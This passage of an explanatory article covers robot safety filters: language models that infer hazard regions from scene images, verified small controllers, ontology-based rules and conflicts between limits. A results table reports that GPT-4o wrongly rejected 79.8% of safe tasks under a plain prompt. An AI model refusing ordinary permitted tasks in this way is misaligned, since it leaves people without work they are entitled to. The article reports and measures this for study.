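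Their own system gives the model an image of the scene and the task. The model first decides whether to reject the task, because some tasks, such as heating a metal cup in a microwave, are unsafe whatever route the robot takes. If it accepts the task, it names pairs of objects and the relation each pair must avoid, and software builds a three-dimensional region from each pair. The filter checks the corners and faces of a box around the held object as well as its centre, so a mug's rim can't hang over a laptop even when the mug's centre is clear of it.

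Sosa Guzmán and colleagues compared seven models, first with an ordinary prompt and then with a fixed set of functions that each model had to fill in. These are four of the models.

| Model | Hazards missed, prompt | Hazards missed, functions | Tasks wrongly rejected, prompt | Tasks wrongly rejected, functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.0% | 7.5% | 79.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.7% | 23.6% | 10.9% | 0.8% |
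| GPT-6 | 2.5% | 3.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6.3% | 10.8% | 0% | 1.6% |

The functions made GPT-4o usable, but the three newer models missed more hazards with the functions than without them. GPT-6 missed few either way, but at a miss rate of 3.8%, a household robot that met 25 hazards a day would miss about one. That may be acceptable when the hazard is a spill on a book, but it is hardly acceptable when the hazard is a gas flame.

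Inference should handle a moving hazard better than a drawn zone, but only if the system keeps observing the scene. Brunke and colleagues map the scene before the arm starts and assume that nothing moves unless the arm moves it, so if someone pushes the laptop aside, the forbidden region stays where the laptop was. CORE keeps observing the scene, but a robot that relies on recognising cones can still miss them, as Waymo's cars did. A drawn zone or a barrier is better for a serious hazard that stays in one place, such as an open stairwell. Inference is most useful for the many small hazards that nobody would bother to draw zones around.

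### Checking a learned controller near a boundary

Engineers increasingly use large neural networks that turn camera images and instructions directly into movements. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes how researchers have begun to add control barrier filters to these networks without changing them. Engineers cannot yet prove before deployment that such a network will never drive a robot into a wall, because the networks are far too large for current verification tools.

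Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, avoid this problem by splitting the controller into two networks, only the smaller of which has to pass the check. The large network reduces the images and instructions to a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. The small network, with two layers of 32 units, receives this list along with simple measurements, such as the distances to nearby walls or the robot's position, and chooses the movement.

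A typical requirement is that the robot must not drive forward when a wall is directly ahead. The verification software divides all possible inputs into blocks and looks for blocks in which the small network always meets the requirements. These inputs include every list of numbers the large network could produce, so the result holds even if the large network's output misrepresents the scene.

The software certified 99.4% of the possible inputs in a simple two-dimensional world, 79% and 91% for two versions of an indoor robot, and 83% for a four-legged robot outdoors. The certificate is statistical and allows up to 0.5% of the certified inputs to be unsafe. For uncertified inputs, a filter checks each movement while the robot is running and replaces any unsafe movement.

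With this filter, no simulated robot broke a requirement, whereas robots without it did so in up to 2.7% of runs. The filter usually reduced performance only slightly, but the success rate of the indoor robot with an off-the-shelf network fell from 80% to 68%. A real wheeled robot had no collisions in 18 runs with the filter and collided in 28% of runs without it. It reached its goal equally often either way. Eighteen runs are too few to establish a low collision rate, because a robot with a 15% chance of colliding in each run would have about a 5% chance of completing all 18 without a collision.

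The method works for boundaries that a distance sensor or a position estimate can detect, such as a wall. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover rules that depend on understanding an image, such as not placing a glass near the edge of a table. The proof therefore wouldn't cover keeping a cup away from a laptop either.

### Combining inferred and fixed regions

Most systems need both types of region, and a safety filter can enforce them together. Brunke and colleagues put the inferred regions, the collision limits and the limits of the arm's joints into the same calculation, and a command has to satisfy all of them. For a drawn zone and an inferred one, this amounts to using the smaller distance:

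h = the smaller of h for the drawn zone and h for the inferred region

If the arm is 0.3 m from a drawn zone and the camera software finds no hazard within 2 m, h is 0.3 m. A missed hazard can then let the robot move where it shouldn't, but, as in CORNAV, it can't give the robot access to a zone that a person has forbidden.

Rules can also depend on the robot's load without a language model. Wu and colleagues criticise systems that take rules from language models because nobody has verified that these rules are complete and consistent. They instead use an ontology, a formal list of categories and the relations between them. Engineers write one rule that a robot with a hazardous load must stay 2 m from people. If the warehouse later adds chemicals as a type of hazardous load, the rule automatically applies to robots carrying them.

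In simulations with unfamiliar types of robot or load, this system had violations in 20% to 40% of runs, compared with 89% to 100% for a hand-written table with ordinary default values. A table that treated everything unfamiliar as the most restricted known case had violations in 17% to 28% of runs, but its robots completed up to 35% fewer deliveries. The ontology still depends on correct labels. The robot will carry a hazardous parcel past people at the ordinary distance if nobody has entered it as hazardous.

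*A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) combines the two approaches over time. Its system starts with a set of written rules and selects those that apply to the current task and scene. A separate model looks for dangers that the rules don't cover. If a reviewing step confirms a new rule, the system adds it to the set. The rules stay in writing after the task ends, so an engineer can read them.

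Each added region makes it more likely that the robot's limits will conflict. A robot between a drawn zone and an approaching person may have no command that satisfies both limits. Brunke and colleagues avoid some conflicts by penalizing the tilt of a cup instead of strictly limiting it, so the arm may tilt the cup a little if it can't otherwise avoid a collision. Wu and colleagues' filter searches for the command that breaks the limits least, but it doesn't yet give people priority over other robots or empty zones. A designer has to set that priority in advance, so that a robot that can't avoid both will cross a line on the floor rather than hit a person.
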